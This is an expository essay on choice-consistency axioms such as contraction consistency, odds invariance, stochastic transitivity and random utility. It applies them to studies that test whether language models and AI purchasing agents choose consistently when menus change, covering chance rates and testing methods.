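Ties and gaps both seem to be common in people's preferences. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) let 138 laboratory subjects pick more than one item from each of 50 menus of consumer goods. Most came close to following a ranking, which usually contained more than three ties. In the *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) experiment, some subjects could also defer the decision. Many whose behaviour did not fit the classical theory were better described by a model in which people choose when one option is best and defer when they cannot compare the options.

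### Simple rules that go in circles

Cycles are common in people too. In a 1991 experiment, 64 per cent of subjects made at least one circular set of choices among just three options. *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2007) cites this result and explains such cycles with a simple procedure in which a person eliminates options by one criterion, then chooses among the rest by another.

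Suppose a purchasing agent drops any product rated at least half a star below another product on the page, then buys the cheapest of the rest.

| Product | Rating | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 4.0 | $10 |
| Standard | 4.3 | $12 |
| Premium | 4.6 | $14 |

The agent chooses Basic over Standard because their ratings are close and Basic is cheaper. It chooses Standard over Premium for the same reason. But it chooses Premium over Basic because their ratings differ by 0.6. When offered all three, the agent buys Standard. This violates α, because it chooses Basic over Standard when Premium is removed.

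Each criterion is orderly on its own. *Sequentially rationalizable choice with transitive rationales* (Au and Kawai, 2011) confirms that cycles still arise in general when the criterion for elimination is transitive and the preference applied after it is a standard one. The procedure can also be a principled way to settle a dispute. Manzini and Mariotti describe an arbitrator who first rejects any allocation if another would make someone better off and nobody worse off, and then picks the fairest of the rest. This can produce the same kind of cycle.

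The procedure can't explain every inconsistency. Manzini and Mariotti prove that a chooser who picks exactly one option from every menu can be following two criteria under this procedure exactly when two conditions hold. One is γ. The other, a weakened form of the weak axiom, applies when the chooser picks x over y when only those two are available, and also picks x from some larger menu containing both. The chooser must then not pick y from any subset of the larger menu that contains x. A driver who picks route B over each alternative when only those two are open, but takes route A when all the roads are open, violates γ, so the procedure can't explain those choices.

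Still, a chooser with a cycle is open to the money pump, even if the cycle comes from a sensible rule. Anyone defending the arbitrator has to deny that a weakness in one possible situation is a fault in all of them. The shopping agent's developer can instead replace the two steps with a single score that weighs ratings against price. That gives a ranking and removes the cycle, but the developer then has to decide how many cents a tenth of a star is worth, which the customer may never have thought about.

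### When the menu changes what an option is

Other violations of α don't involve cycles. *Internal Consistency of Choice* (Sen, 1993) gives the example of a party guest who is offered a tray with several pears and one apple, and takes a pear. He prefers apples and would have taken one if there had been two, but he thinks it rude to take the last fruit of its kind.

Luce and Raiffa had described a similar case in 1957. A diner in an unfamiliar restaurant can have steak or fish, and orders fish. The waiter then returns to say that frog's legs and fried snails are also available, and the diner switches to steak. He reasons that a mediocre restaurant would ruin a steak, but that only good restaurants serve frog's legs and snails.

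Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, point out a difference between these cases. The diner wants a well-cooked steak, which we can describe without mentioning the menu, and he uses the menu only as evidence about the kitchen. We cannot state the guest's concern without mentioning what else is on the tray. So they should react differently if the added option disappears. If somebody takes the second apple, the guest should go back to pears. If the snails sell out, the diner should stay with steak because he still knows that the kitchen is good, so a dealer could not make money from him by repeatedly adding and removing snails.

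Sen concluded that the idea of purely internal consistency is "essentially confused" and that we cannot tell whether choices are consistent without knowing something about the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

### The redescription reply and its price

The standard reply is that we have described the options badly. "The last apple" and "one of two apples" are different options, and so are "steak from an unknown kitchen" and "steak from a good kitchen". Once we describe them properly, the menus no longer offer the same things, so the violation disappears.

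Bhattacharyya and colleagues make this reply precise. For each option x, they sort the menus that contain it into groups, so that choosing x means the same thing from every menu in a group. Each new option is x together with one of these groups. If all the menus fall into one group, the original conditions apply unchanged. At the other extreme, each menu is its own group, so every option becomes "x, chosen from this exact menu". No two menus then have an option in common, so it is logically impossible for any chooser, even a program that picks at random, to violate the conditions.

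Bossert and Suzumura propose a less drastic repair, which is to remove from each menu the options it would be rude to choose and apply the usual conditions to the rest. Bhattacharyya and colleagues object that people sometimes break a norm when they want something enough. For example, someone who loves mangoes and hasn't eaten one for five years may take the last mango, but would leave the last pear.

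Gustafsson proposes to stop redescription from excusing every inconsistency by treating two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires us to be indifferent between them. Taking the last apple then counts as a different outcome from taking one of two, because it is reasonable to care about manners. But Jones cannot escape the money pump by distinguishing "A for a fee" from "A for a fee when I could have had it free", because Gustafsson thinks it irrational to care about that difference for its own sake. The proposal therefore relies on a judgement about what it is reasonable to care about, and Sen was right that choices alone cannot supply that judgement.

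A failed consistency test is therefore evidence that the chooser is inconsistent or that the tester has not described the options as the chooser sees them. Bhattacharyya and colleagues add that the tester can never be sure the description is right, because there is no limit to the concerns a chooser might have.

### What a fair test needs

A tester can at least rule out the most likely good reasons for a violation. Suppose the car assistant recommends the umbrella when the options are an umbrella and a jacket, but the jacket when snow chains are added. It may have inferred from the chains that the weather is cold, much as the diner inferred that the kitchen was good. If each question starts a new conversation, the model lacks this evidence when the chains aren't listed, so its answers will look like a plain violation of α. Stating the temperature in every prompt would help. It would be better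 to mention the chains in both prompts and say in one that they are locked away, so that the evidence about the weather stays the same and only the available options differ.

Ties need a separate check because a choice from a pair straightforwardly reveals a preference only if we assume that preferences are complete, as Danan (2005) explains in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*. Repeating the question does not show whether a tie reflects indifference or indecisiveness. *Indecisiveness and stochastic choice* (2022) discusses how either can produce varying answers.

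A better test uses Gustafsson's small defects. If a model accepts both the umbrella and the raincoat, the tester can charge a dollar for the umbrella and ask again. A model that was indifferent should now choose the raincoat. If it still accepts both, it may be unable to compare the two items, or it may have ignored the charge. To check whether it ignored the charge, the tester also has to ask it to choose between the free umbrella and the same umbrella for a dollar.

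## Consistency when the answer varies from call to call

Suppose a developer asks a model a hundred times whether an umbrella or a raincoat is better protection against rain, and gets "umbrella" 70 times and "raincoat" 30 times. Recording only the more frequent answer, or recording both as chosen, would lose the 70 to 30 split. Theories of random choice keep this information by describing a chooser with P(x, A), the probability of picking x from menu A, and restate the consistency conditions for these probabilities.

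Economists who study demand usually read the probability of choosing an option as the share of a population that prefers it. Psychologists read it as variation in one person's choices, as He and Natenzon (2023) point out in *Moderate Utility*. Repeated calls to a language model look like the psychologists' case, but the model learned from text by many people, so both readings have supporters.

### Conditions on choice probabilities

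*Regularity* requires that adding an option to a menu never makes another option more likely:

if x ∈ A ⊆ B, then P(x, A) ≥ P(x, B).

When every probability is 0 or 1, this condition is exactly α. Shoppers are known to violate it. In the attraction effect, for example, a product sells better once a clearly inferior version of it is also on offer. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik, 2026) proposes an explanation for this effect.

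*Odds invariance*, which R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959, is more demanding. The ratio P(x, A)/P(y, A) must be the same for every menu A that contains both x and y. If all the probabilities are positive, this is equivalent to giving each option a fixed weight w and choosing in proportion to the weights:

P(x, A) = w(x) / Σ w(z), summing over every z in A.

The probabilities from the full menu can serve as the weights. Odds invariance implies regularity, because a new option adds its weight to the denominator and does not change w(x).

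Transitivity has a weak and a strong form. Suppose the chooser picks x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time. *Weak stochastic transitivity* requires it to pick x over z at least half the time. *Strong stochastic transitivity* requires it to pick x over z at least as often as the higher of the other two rates. If a model picks the umbrella over the jacket 80 per cent of the time and the jacket over the keys 90 per cent of the time, then picking the umbrella over the keys 55 per cent of the time satisfies the weak form but not the strong form, which requires at least 90 per cent. A chooser with fixed weights always satisfies the strong form because its odds multiply. In this example, its odds of 4 to 1 and 9 to 1 would give 36 to 1, or about 97 per cent.

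A *random utility* chooser draws a strict ranking from a fixed probability distribution each time it chooses, and picks whatever that ranking puts highest on the menu. H. D. Block and Jacob Marschak studied this model in 1960. It implies regularity, since any ranking with x on top of a large menu also has x on top of a smaller one. It does not imply even weak transitivity. Suppose a model draws each of these rankings a third of the time:

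- umbrella ≻ raincoat ≻ jacket
- raincoat ≻ jacket ≻ umbrella
- jacket ≻ umbrella ≻ raincoat

It then picks the umbrella over the raincoat, the raincoat over the jacket, and the jacket over the umbrella, each two times in three. The majority answers form a cycle, even though each individual answer comes from a consistent ranking. This is Condorcet's voting paradox, with randomly drawn rankings in place of voters.

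Random utility does limit how strong such a cycle can be. No ranking can put x over y, y over z and z over x, so each ranking contains at most two of the three, and the probabilities of the three answers cannot add up to more than 2. A model that gave each answer 90 per cent of the time would exceed that limit. A chooser can also satisfy weak transitivity but fail random utility. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chooser that always picks x over y and y over z, but picks x over z only half the time. Every ranking that fits the first two answers puts x over z, so under random utility the chooser would always pick x over z.

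### Three conditions with one name

"Independence of irrelevant alternatives" can refer to α, to odds invariance, or to a condition on voting rules in Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow's condition requires that a group's ranking of x against y depend only on how each voter ranks x against y. It compares elections with the same options but different voter opinions, whereas α and odds invariance compare different menus offered to the same chooser.

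The Borda count gives an option one point for each option that a voter ranks below it. If the group counts the points once and then always takes the highest-scoring option still available, it follows a single ranking and so satisfies α. Even then, the Borda count breaks Arrow's condition. Suppose three voters rank umbrella ≻ raincoat ≻ jacket, and two rank raincoat ≻ jacket ≻ umbrella. The raincoat wins with 7 points to the umbrella's 6. If the two voters move the jacket to the bottom of their rankings, the umbrella wins by 8 to 7, although nobody has changed their mind about umbrella against raincoat.

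A program that picks at random with equal probabilities satisfies odds invariance, but its individual answers will soon violate α. So when a paper reports that a model violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, the reader has to check whether it tested odds invariance or α. Buchanan and Foster use the term to mean odds invariance.

### What softmax guarantees

The softmax rule, which turns a model's token scores u into probabilities, has the same form as Luce's rule, with weight exp(uᵢ/τ) for token i. The odds between two tokens are therefore

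P(i)/P(j) = exp((uᵢ − uⱼ)/τ),

and no other token's score appears in the formula. The rule is also a random utility model. Take each token's score, add an independent random number from a bell-like but lopsided distribution called the Gumbel, multiplied by τ, and pick the token with the highest total. As Buchanan and Foster explain, this gives exactly the softmax probabilities. Economists know it as the logit model and have used it since the 1970s to study travel and shopping. They have to estimate a shopper's scores from purchases, but with an open-weight language model they can read the scores directly.

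This holds within one prompt. If a developer blocks the token C after the model has computed its scores, the odds of A against B stay the same. But if the developer deletes option C from the prompt, the model processes a different text and computes new scores for A and B. A's score could be 2 above B's in one prompt and 1 below it in the other, and softmax would turn both pairs into valid probabilities. Any positive probabilities on a single menu fit Luce's form, because they can serve as their own weights. The form can therefore be tested only by comparing menus, and whether the odds hold across menus depends on the model's training, not on the softmax rule.

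Transitivity is also an empirical matter, because comparing three pairs takes three prompts. A model can do well on transitivity but badly on odds invariance. In Buchanan and Foster's portfolio experiment, Gemma 4 (31B) ranked triples consistently 97 per cent of the time, but scored only 0.12 out of 1 for keeping its odds when a clearly worse portfolio was added to the menu. That score corresponds to odds changing by a factor of about fifteen.

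Temperature can change the result of one of these tests. Suppose the score gap is 2 for x over y, 2 for y over z, and only 0.5 for x over z. At temperature 1, the probabilities of choosing x over y, y over z and z over x are 0.88, 0.88 and 0.38. They add up to 2.14, which is above the limit of 2, so no mixture of rankings fits. At temperature 2, the same scores give 0.73, 0.73 and 0.44, which add up to 1.90, and a mixture does fit. Neither form of stochastic transitivity has this problem, because changing the temperature leaves the larger gaps larger.

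### The red bus and the blue bus

The standard objection to odds invariance concerns duplicate options. A commuter takes the car 60 per cent of the time and the blue bus 40 per cent. The bus company then adds a red bus on the same route at the same times, and the commuter does not care about colour.

| Menu | Car | Blue bus | Red bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| car, blue bus | 60% | 40% | |
| car, red bus | 60% | | 40% |
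| blue bus, red bus | | 50% | 50% |
| all three, if colour is irrelevant | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| all three, under odds invariance | 43% | 29% | 29% |

The commuter still drives 60 per cent of the time and now takes each bus 20 per cent of the time. The odds of choosing the car over the blue bus have risen from 3:2 to 3:1, which breaks odds invariance. To keep the odds at 3:2, the commuter would have to drive less often just because a bus was painted a different colour.

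The commuter's ranking is stable, with the car first on every menu that has it and the buses tied. Strong stochastic transitivity and regularity both hold. The behaviour also fits a random utility model, since the commuter prefers the car on 60 per cent of days and either bus on the rest, with a coin toss for the colour. Only odds invariance fails. Weights of 3, 2 and 2 fit all three pairs exactly, so pairwise comparisons cannot reveal the failure and a tester has to look at the full menu. *Scaling preferences using probabilistic choice models* warns more generally that odds invariance can fail when some options resemble each other.

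It would often be bad for a purchasing agent to keep the same odds between two products regardless of what else is on offer. If such an agent chose a rival's product 60 per cent of the time and a seller's 40 per cent, the seller could list the same item twice and raise its share of purchases from 40 to 57 per cent.

However, adding a second bus can change the ranking. Suppose the commuter prefers the bus on 60 per cent of days instead. When only one bus runs, the commuter takes it on 60 per cent of days and the car on 40. When both run, each bus gets 30 per cent, so the car becomes the most frequent choice at 40. A developer who records only the most frequent answer will see a violation of α, although the commuter's preferences have not changed. Repeating a question and keeping the most frequent answer therefore does not guarantee consistent choices.

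### One noisy ranking or several

Researchers often treat a model's inconsistent answers as noise around a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this assumption in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, using seven open-weight models, several of which reason before they answer. In each of four tasks, the models compared every pair from a list of 50 items. They chose the funnier of two jokes, which of two people a self-driving car should sacrifice (from the Moral Machine, a collection of such dilemmas), the US city with more people, and the isotope with the longer half-life. Each model saw every pair in four wordings and both orders, with random letters as labels, and was sampled repeatedly.

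If a model has one fixed score per item and adds independent noise from the same distribution to both scores before comparing them, its choices satisfy strong transitivity. When x scores above y and y above z, the gap between x and z is at least as large as each of the other two gaps, so noise reverses that comparison no more often than the others. Chawla and colleagues measured how far each model's answers fell short of this requirement, averaged over triples. Because limited sampling alone produces some shortfall, they fitted the best single-ranking account to each model's answers without assuming a particular shape for the noise, simulated 1,000 sets of answers from it, and compared the simulated shortfalls with the measured one.

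They rejected the single ranking in nearly all cases. In one example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and, by a wide margin, the old woman rather than the athlete. The excess shortfall also appeared when they held the wording and order fixed, so it did not come from mixing prompts. In a typical condition, it was about 9 percentage points for OLMo 3 on the Moral Machine dilemmas but 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 on city populations, where a single ranking is a very good approximation even though the test rejects it.

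They then fitted a mixture model with up to five components, each with its own score for every item. For each answer, the mixture model draws one component. With some probability the answer is then a fair coin toss, and otherwise it is a logit choice based on that component's scores. The table gives the effective number of components, which is 1 when one component has all the weight and rises as the weight spreads out. A dagger marks fits where estimation did not converge properly.

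| Model | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | Populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64† | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49† | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81† | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97† | 1.00 | 1.11 |

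Of the 28 fits, 19 have clearly more than one component, and four of those carry the warning. The highest counts are also doubtful. When Chawla and colleagues tested the procedure on artificial data, it recovered the components less well when there were five, and failed when most answers were coin tosses. It allowed at most five components, so a count of 4.89 could mean five or more.

To check whether the extra components were just fitting noise, they hid a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted those answers from the rest. The mixture matched or beat a single ranking in most cases, with the largest gains on half-lives and the Moral Machine. Several models had two or more components on jokes and populations, but the mixture gained little or nothing there, so the component counts for those tasks are weak evidence of separate rankings.

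The components represent different things in different tasks. Human answers to the Moral Machine split into a group of 59 per cent that protects children and pregnant women, a group of 26 per cent that protects doctors and executives, and a remainder. Gemma 4 had a single component, which resembled the larger human group. But DeepSeek-R1 had three components for city populations, a question with right answers. Two of them, with a combined weight of 41 per cent, ranked Denver third among the 50 cities, while the dominant one ranked it 41st. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, and it is a reason not to read every component as a set of values.

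The paper wrongly states that all random utility models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. This is true of models with independent, identically distributed noise, such as logit and probit, which *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) groups under simple scalability. But random utility models in Block and Marschak's sense can violate it, and the three rankings of rainwear above violate even the weak form. A mixture of rankings is a random utility model. So is the mixture that Chawla and colleagues fitted, because logit choice and coin tosses are both random utility models, and averaging such models gives another. Their test therefore rejects a single ranking with independent noise, but not random utility in general, which includes their preferred explanation.

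### Whether a mixture of rankings fits

A mixture can predict better than a single noisy ranking and still fit poorly. Wasson and colleagues tested whether any mixture fits. They asked five models which of two situations was morally worse, with each situation violating one of seven moral principles, such as fairness or loyalty. They used six sets of situations, from severe to mild, and presented each in two orders. They read the probabilities of the two answer labels directly from the models, which eliminated sampling error but required them to switch off the models' reasoning.

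Of the resulting 60 sets of choices, 36 (60 per cent) satisfied weak transitivity, compared with the 0.24 per cent expected if a coin toss settled the direction of each pair. Only 13 of the 60 fitted a mixture of rankings. GPT-5.2 did best on weak transitivity, with 10 of its 12 sets passing, but only 5 of the 12 fitted a mixture. Reversing the order of the two situations changed the ranking, or the violations, in 26 of 30 cases.

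Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's probabilities over its 12 sets, and the averages for four of the five models fitted a mixture. Gemini 2.5 Flash had not fitted one on any single set. Averaging can produce a fit because the average of several mixtures is always a mixture, and the average of probabilities that don't fit a mixture can sometimes fit one too.

This matters for Chawla and colleagues' components because they pooled each model's answers across all four wordings and both orders before fitting the mixture. They repeated the transitivity test within each wording and order, but not the mixture fit. Some components could therefore reflect a wording or an order of presentation rather than a ranking that the model switches to or from when it gets the same prompt twice. Fitting the mixture separately to each of the eight conditions would help settle this. Pairwise counts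 still could not show whether a component lasts through a conversation, because the fitted mixture draws a new component for every answer.

Larger menus allow a stricter test. Under random utility, the quantity

1 − P(x, {x, y}) − P(x, {x, z}) + P(x, {x, y, z})

is the probability of drawing a ranking with x in last place, so it cannot be negative. Block and Marschak derived inequalities of this kind for any number of options, and Jean-Claude Falmagne proved in 1978 that a chooser who satisfies all of them on every menu is a random utility chooser. Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026), in *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models*, found a fast way to check how far a set of choices is from satisfying them when some menus are missing. They had GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash choose among 18 Apple Watches from 8,807 menus of different sizes, 2,000 times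 per menu, with the watches in random order each time.

Both models failed the test, with GPT-6 Luna at a distance of 13.4 from random utility and DeepSeek at 7.2. Chang and colleagues' result means that no population of shoppers with fixed rankings, however varied, would have produced either model's choices. Always picking the first watch on the list cannot explain the failure. Because the list was randomly ordered, that habit would give every watch an equal chance, as would a uniform mixture of all rankings.

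## What happens to model choices when the menu changes

The simplest way to test α on a language model is to ask it to choose from a menu, remove an option it did not choose, and ask again. A switch to another option suggests a violation of α, but the model might have switched even if the tester had repeated the same prompt, or it might have reacted to the new order of the options.

### How to run the test

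1. Ask for a choice from a menu of n options, in a new conversation.
2. Remove one option that the model did not choose, leave the rest of the prompt alone, and ask again. Removing the chosen option tests nothing, because α is silent on what should replace it.
3. Show both menus in every order, or in a random sample of orders if there are too many. Deleting an option moves up everything listed below it, so a position effect can look like an effect of the menu.
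4. Send each prompt several times, to measure how often the answer changes when the prompt does not.
5. Work out the *chance rate*, the violation rate that a chooser picking at random would show on the same menus, and compare.

A tester can also add an option instead of removing one. The model then violates α only if it switches from one old option to another. A switch to the new option is consistent with α, since the model may rank that option highest.

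Each menu has to be tested repeatedly because a model with stable odds will still violate α if the tester samples its answers. Suppose a model picks the umbrella, the raincoat and the jacket with odds of 8 to 1 to 1, and the remaining options keep their relative odds when one is removed. If the tester removes an unchosen option at random, the model's pick changes in 23 per cent of trials. But two identical calls with the full menu disagree 34 per cent of the time, so these changes are not evidence that removing an option affected the model's relative odds.

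Recent models can give different answers to identical requests. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on 1,700 exam questions, asking each question eight times in the same order and eight times in different orders. At low reasoning effort, GPT-6.1-sol gave the same answer to all eight identical requests on 82 per cent of questions, and GLM-5.3-Flash on 42 per cent. Changing the order raised the share of questions with an inconsistent answer by only 2 to 7 percentage points. A tester who presented each menu once would have attributed much of this ordinary variation to the order or the menu.

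It is also a mistake to assume that a model that gives the same answer to identical requests will keep that answer when the options are reordered. Song and colleagues also tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option on a list instead of writing text, and found that reordering the options raised its rate of changed answers by about 26 percentage points. One open imitation of Jev gave the same answer to every question in all eight identical requests, but 23 per cent of its initially correct answers became wrong at least once when the order changed.

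### Chance rates

A chooser that picks at random takes some option from the menu of n. The tester removes one of the others, and the chooser picks again from the n − 1 that remain. It repeats its first pick with probability 1/(n − 1), so it violates α with probability

1 − 1/(n − 1) = (n − 2)/(n − 1).

If a tester removes an option that the model didn't choose from a menu of n options, a model that picks at random will fail the consistency test, by switching to a different option, with probability (n − 2)/(n − 1). That is half the time on menus of three, two thirds on menus of four, and 89 per cent on menus of ten. If the tester instead removes any option at random, and records a pass whenever it was the chosen one, the failure rate falls to (n − 2)/n, or one third on menus of three.

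If a model chooses at random from each of the three pairs in a triple, two of the eight equally likely results are cycles, so the chance rate is 1/4. Some researchers score only the triples in which the first two answers form a chain, with x over y and y over z. The chance rate is then 1/2, because one of the two possible third answers, z over x, completes a cycle.

| Test | Chance rate of a violation |
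|---|---|
| α, three options, remove one unchosen | 50% |
| α, ten options, remove one unchosen | 89% |
| Add a third option to a pair, count switches between the old two | 33% |
| Pick from a triple must also win both of its pairs | 75% |
| Cycles, all triples | 25% |
| Cycles, only triples that start with a chain | 50% |

Random answers fail tests on whole rankings even more often. *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking* (2024) requires the original options to stay in exactly the same order when others are added. With five original options, a random ranking fails this test more than 99 per cent of the time.

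### Film recommendations

Some of the highest recorded rates of preference axiom violations come from film recommendation tasks. In *Do LLM Recommenders Obey Preference Axioms?*, presented at ICLR 2026, Upadhyay tested four small open models from 2023 and 2024 (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini) on tasks built from MovieLens-100K, a public collection of 100,000 film ratings.

| Condition | Violations across the four models |
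|---|---|
| α | 37–65% |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | 30–59% |
| Transitivity | 5–13% |
| β | 4–6% |

Upadhyay concludes that these models are far less consistent when choosing from sets than when comparing pairs. At the midpoint of each range, α violations are nearly six times as common as cycles, but much of this gap comes from their different chance rates. Relative to chance, with cycles counted over all triples, α violations are 2.8 times as common as cycles on menus of three and 1.6 times as common on menus of ten. The highest violation rate, 65 per cent, would be above chance on menus of three, which would point to a systematic cause such as labels that shift when an option is removed. On menus of ten, it would be well below chance.

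Even a single noisy ranking produces a gap like this. The model with odds of 8 to 1 to 1 violates α in 23 per cent of trials but produces a cycle in only 10 per cent of triples. As shares of the rates under random choice, the two are close (46 and 40 per cent), as expected, since the same noise causes both. So the gap in the raw figures does not show that these models treat menus differently from pairs. Part of the α rate could also come from the order of the films, because *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2025) found that language models rank the same candidates quite differently when the prompt lists them in another order.

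The low β rates are even harder to interpret, because a β rate means little unless we know how many films the model had to name. A recommender that names one film cannot violate β, but one that must always name two, like Assistant C with its two places on the screen, can violate it while following its ranking perfectly.

Newer models are at least consistent when choosing between two films. In *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), eight models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano, repeated their choices 96 to 100 per cent of the time at temperature 0, and their pairwise preferences were close to a single ranking. The experiment did not vary the size of the menu, so it is unknown whether these models would do better than Upadhyay's on α.

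### Odds that change while the choice stays the same

Upadhyay's α test records which option a model picks. Other researchers record probabilities, which can change substantially without changing the pick. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives an example from the World Values Survey. Asked how important family is in life, a model might give 84 per cent to "very important" and 7 per cent to "not very important". Removing the answer "not at all important" might change those figures to 75 and 15. The odds between the two answers would fall from 12:1 to 5:1, even though the removed answer had received hardly any probability. The most likely answer stays the same, so the model satisfies α despite violating odds invariance.

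Buchanan and Foster measured both kinds of consistency in their portfolio experiment. The twelve models, which answered without reasoning first, range from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, both from 2024, to Claude 4.6 Sonnet from 2026. Besides the share of probability on valid labels, they computed five diagnostics, each equal to 1 for a perfectly consistent model:

- *Monotonicity*: the model favours a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk.
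- *Continuity*: as a portfolio improves in small steps from worse than a reference to better, the model's preference crosses over somewhere on the way.
- *Transitivity*: in triples whose first two answers form a chain, the third answer agrees.
- *Symmetry* (they call it reflexivity): when options A and B are the same portfolio, each label gets half the probability.
- *Odds invariance*: the odds between two portfolios stay the same when a third, worse than both, joins the menu.

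All twelve models scored 1.000 on monotonicity and continuity. To compute the odds index, Buchanan and Foster take D, the change in the log of the odds between the two original portfolios when the third appears, and set

I = 2 / (1 + exp|D|).

Solving for the change gives exp|D| = 2/I − 1, so an index of 0.5 means the odds changed by a factor of three. The last column of the table applies this formula to each model's average index, so it gives the typical size of the change, not an exact average.

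| Model | Symmetry | Transitivity | Odds index | Odds change by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 | 1.2 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 | 1.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 | 1.6 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 | 2.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 | 2.4 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 | 3.0 |
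| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 | 5.1 |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 | 15.4 |

Transitivity is high in every model. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored lowest, violating it in 14 per cent of chains, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Symmetry is near zero in most models, meaning that they put almost all the probability on one label when the two portfolios are identical. This doesn't affect an investor, because both labels lead to the same portfolio. Buchanan and Foster suggest that the same sensitivity to position makes the odds less stable when the menu grows, since models with lower symmetry also tend to have less stable odds. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is a clear exception, with a symmetry of zero but some of the most stable odds.

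How much a change in odds matters depends on where the odds started. If Gemma 4 prefers one portfolio by 1,000 to 1, a fifteenfold fall leaves the odds at 65 to 1, and the model will still choose that portfolio 98 per cent of the time. If the odds started at 2 to 1, the same fall would reverse its preference. Buchanan and Foster find that the models' rankings are fairly stable but the strength of their preferences is not, and that this instability affects their choices only when they are nearly indifferent between the options.

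Comparing models by this index can mislead, because it penalises strong preferences. Buchanan and Foster estimate that one extra unit of utility (one percentage point of return, before any penalty for risk) multiplies the odds of choosing an option by 4.4 for Gemma 4 and by 1.04 for Llama 3.1 (8B). Using these estimates, we can express the effect of the third portfolio as roughly 1.8 points of return for Gemma 4, 4.2 for Llama 3.1 and 0.4 for Gemini. By this measure, Gemma 4 is steadier than Llama 3.1, although the table ranks Llama 3.1 first and Gemma 4 last.

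Sampling error also lowers the scores of the GPT and Claude models, because Buchanan and Foster had to estimate these models' probabilities from repeated answers, 50 for each three-option menu. If a model always had an even chance of choosing either of two portfolios, comparing two sets of 50 answers would still give an index of about 0.85. The open models avoid this error because their probabilities can be read directly.

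### Adding one option to a classifier's menu

The tester has to repeat every menu to separate real shifts in the model's choices from noise. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) did this in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, making 299,463 calls to Jev 1.13 in October 2026 after preregistering their hypotheses and analysis. The model had to identify what a customer or user wanted, based on a short message, or the topic of a news article. Because these questions have right answers, the experiment measures consistency but not taste.

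For each message they took the right label and the wrong label that Jev found most plausible. They showed the two alone, in both orders, and then with a third label in all six orders. Their measure was the change in the log odds between the original two, ΔL. Since two noisy measurements differ even if the menu has no effect, they also ran each set of prompts twice and computed

y = ΔL² − (n₂² + n₃²)/2,

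where n₂ and n₃ are the differences between the two runs with two and with three options. If adding an option does nothing, y averages zero, however noisy the model is. Its square root, once averaged over messages, gives the typical size of the systematic shift.

On the messages where both labels were plausible, the log odds shifted by 0.20 to 0.52, depending on the label and the data, which changes the odds by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7. Adding a news topic to a list of banking requests shifted the log odds between the two banking labels by 0.20, even though the news topic received at most 0.1 per cent of the probability. Normalisation alone would have left those odds unchanged, so Jev's score for a label must depend on the other labels in the list.

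Jev's top choice changed less often. Across all the banking messages, adding an ordinary label changed it in 5 to 6 per cent of cases, compared with 1 per cent when an identical call was repeated. On messages with two plausible labels, it changed in 14 to 16 per cent of cases. Some of these switches may have been to the new label itself, which would not violate α, so these figures are upper bounds on the rate of α violations.

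### The red bus in a list of labels

The odds between two options can reasonably change when a new option duplicates one of them, as in the example of the commuter with two buses. Rajput and colleagues tested this by adding a paraphrase of the wrong label. If the odds between the original labels stayed fixed, the right label would lose probability to the paraphrase, as the car did to the second bus. If Jev treated the two wordings as pure duplicates, they would split the wrong label's share and the right label would keep its probability.

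| | Right label | Wrong label | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.656 | 0.344 | |
| After, as measured | 0.640 | 0.236 | 0.124 |
| After, with fixed odds | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| After, as pure duplicates | 0.656 | 0.172 | 0.172 |

Jev protects the right label almost completely, as a sensible commuter would. But it gives the paraphrase only a third of the probability that the two wordings share, so it does not treat them as equivalent. A failure of odds invariance here is mostly good behaviour, so simply counting failures would penalise Jev for it. The top answer changed in 15 per cent of all the banking messages, more often than with other labels, but that figure would include any harmless switches between the two wordings.

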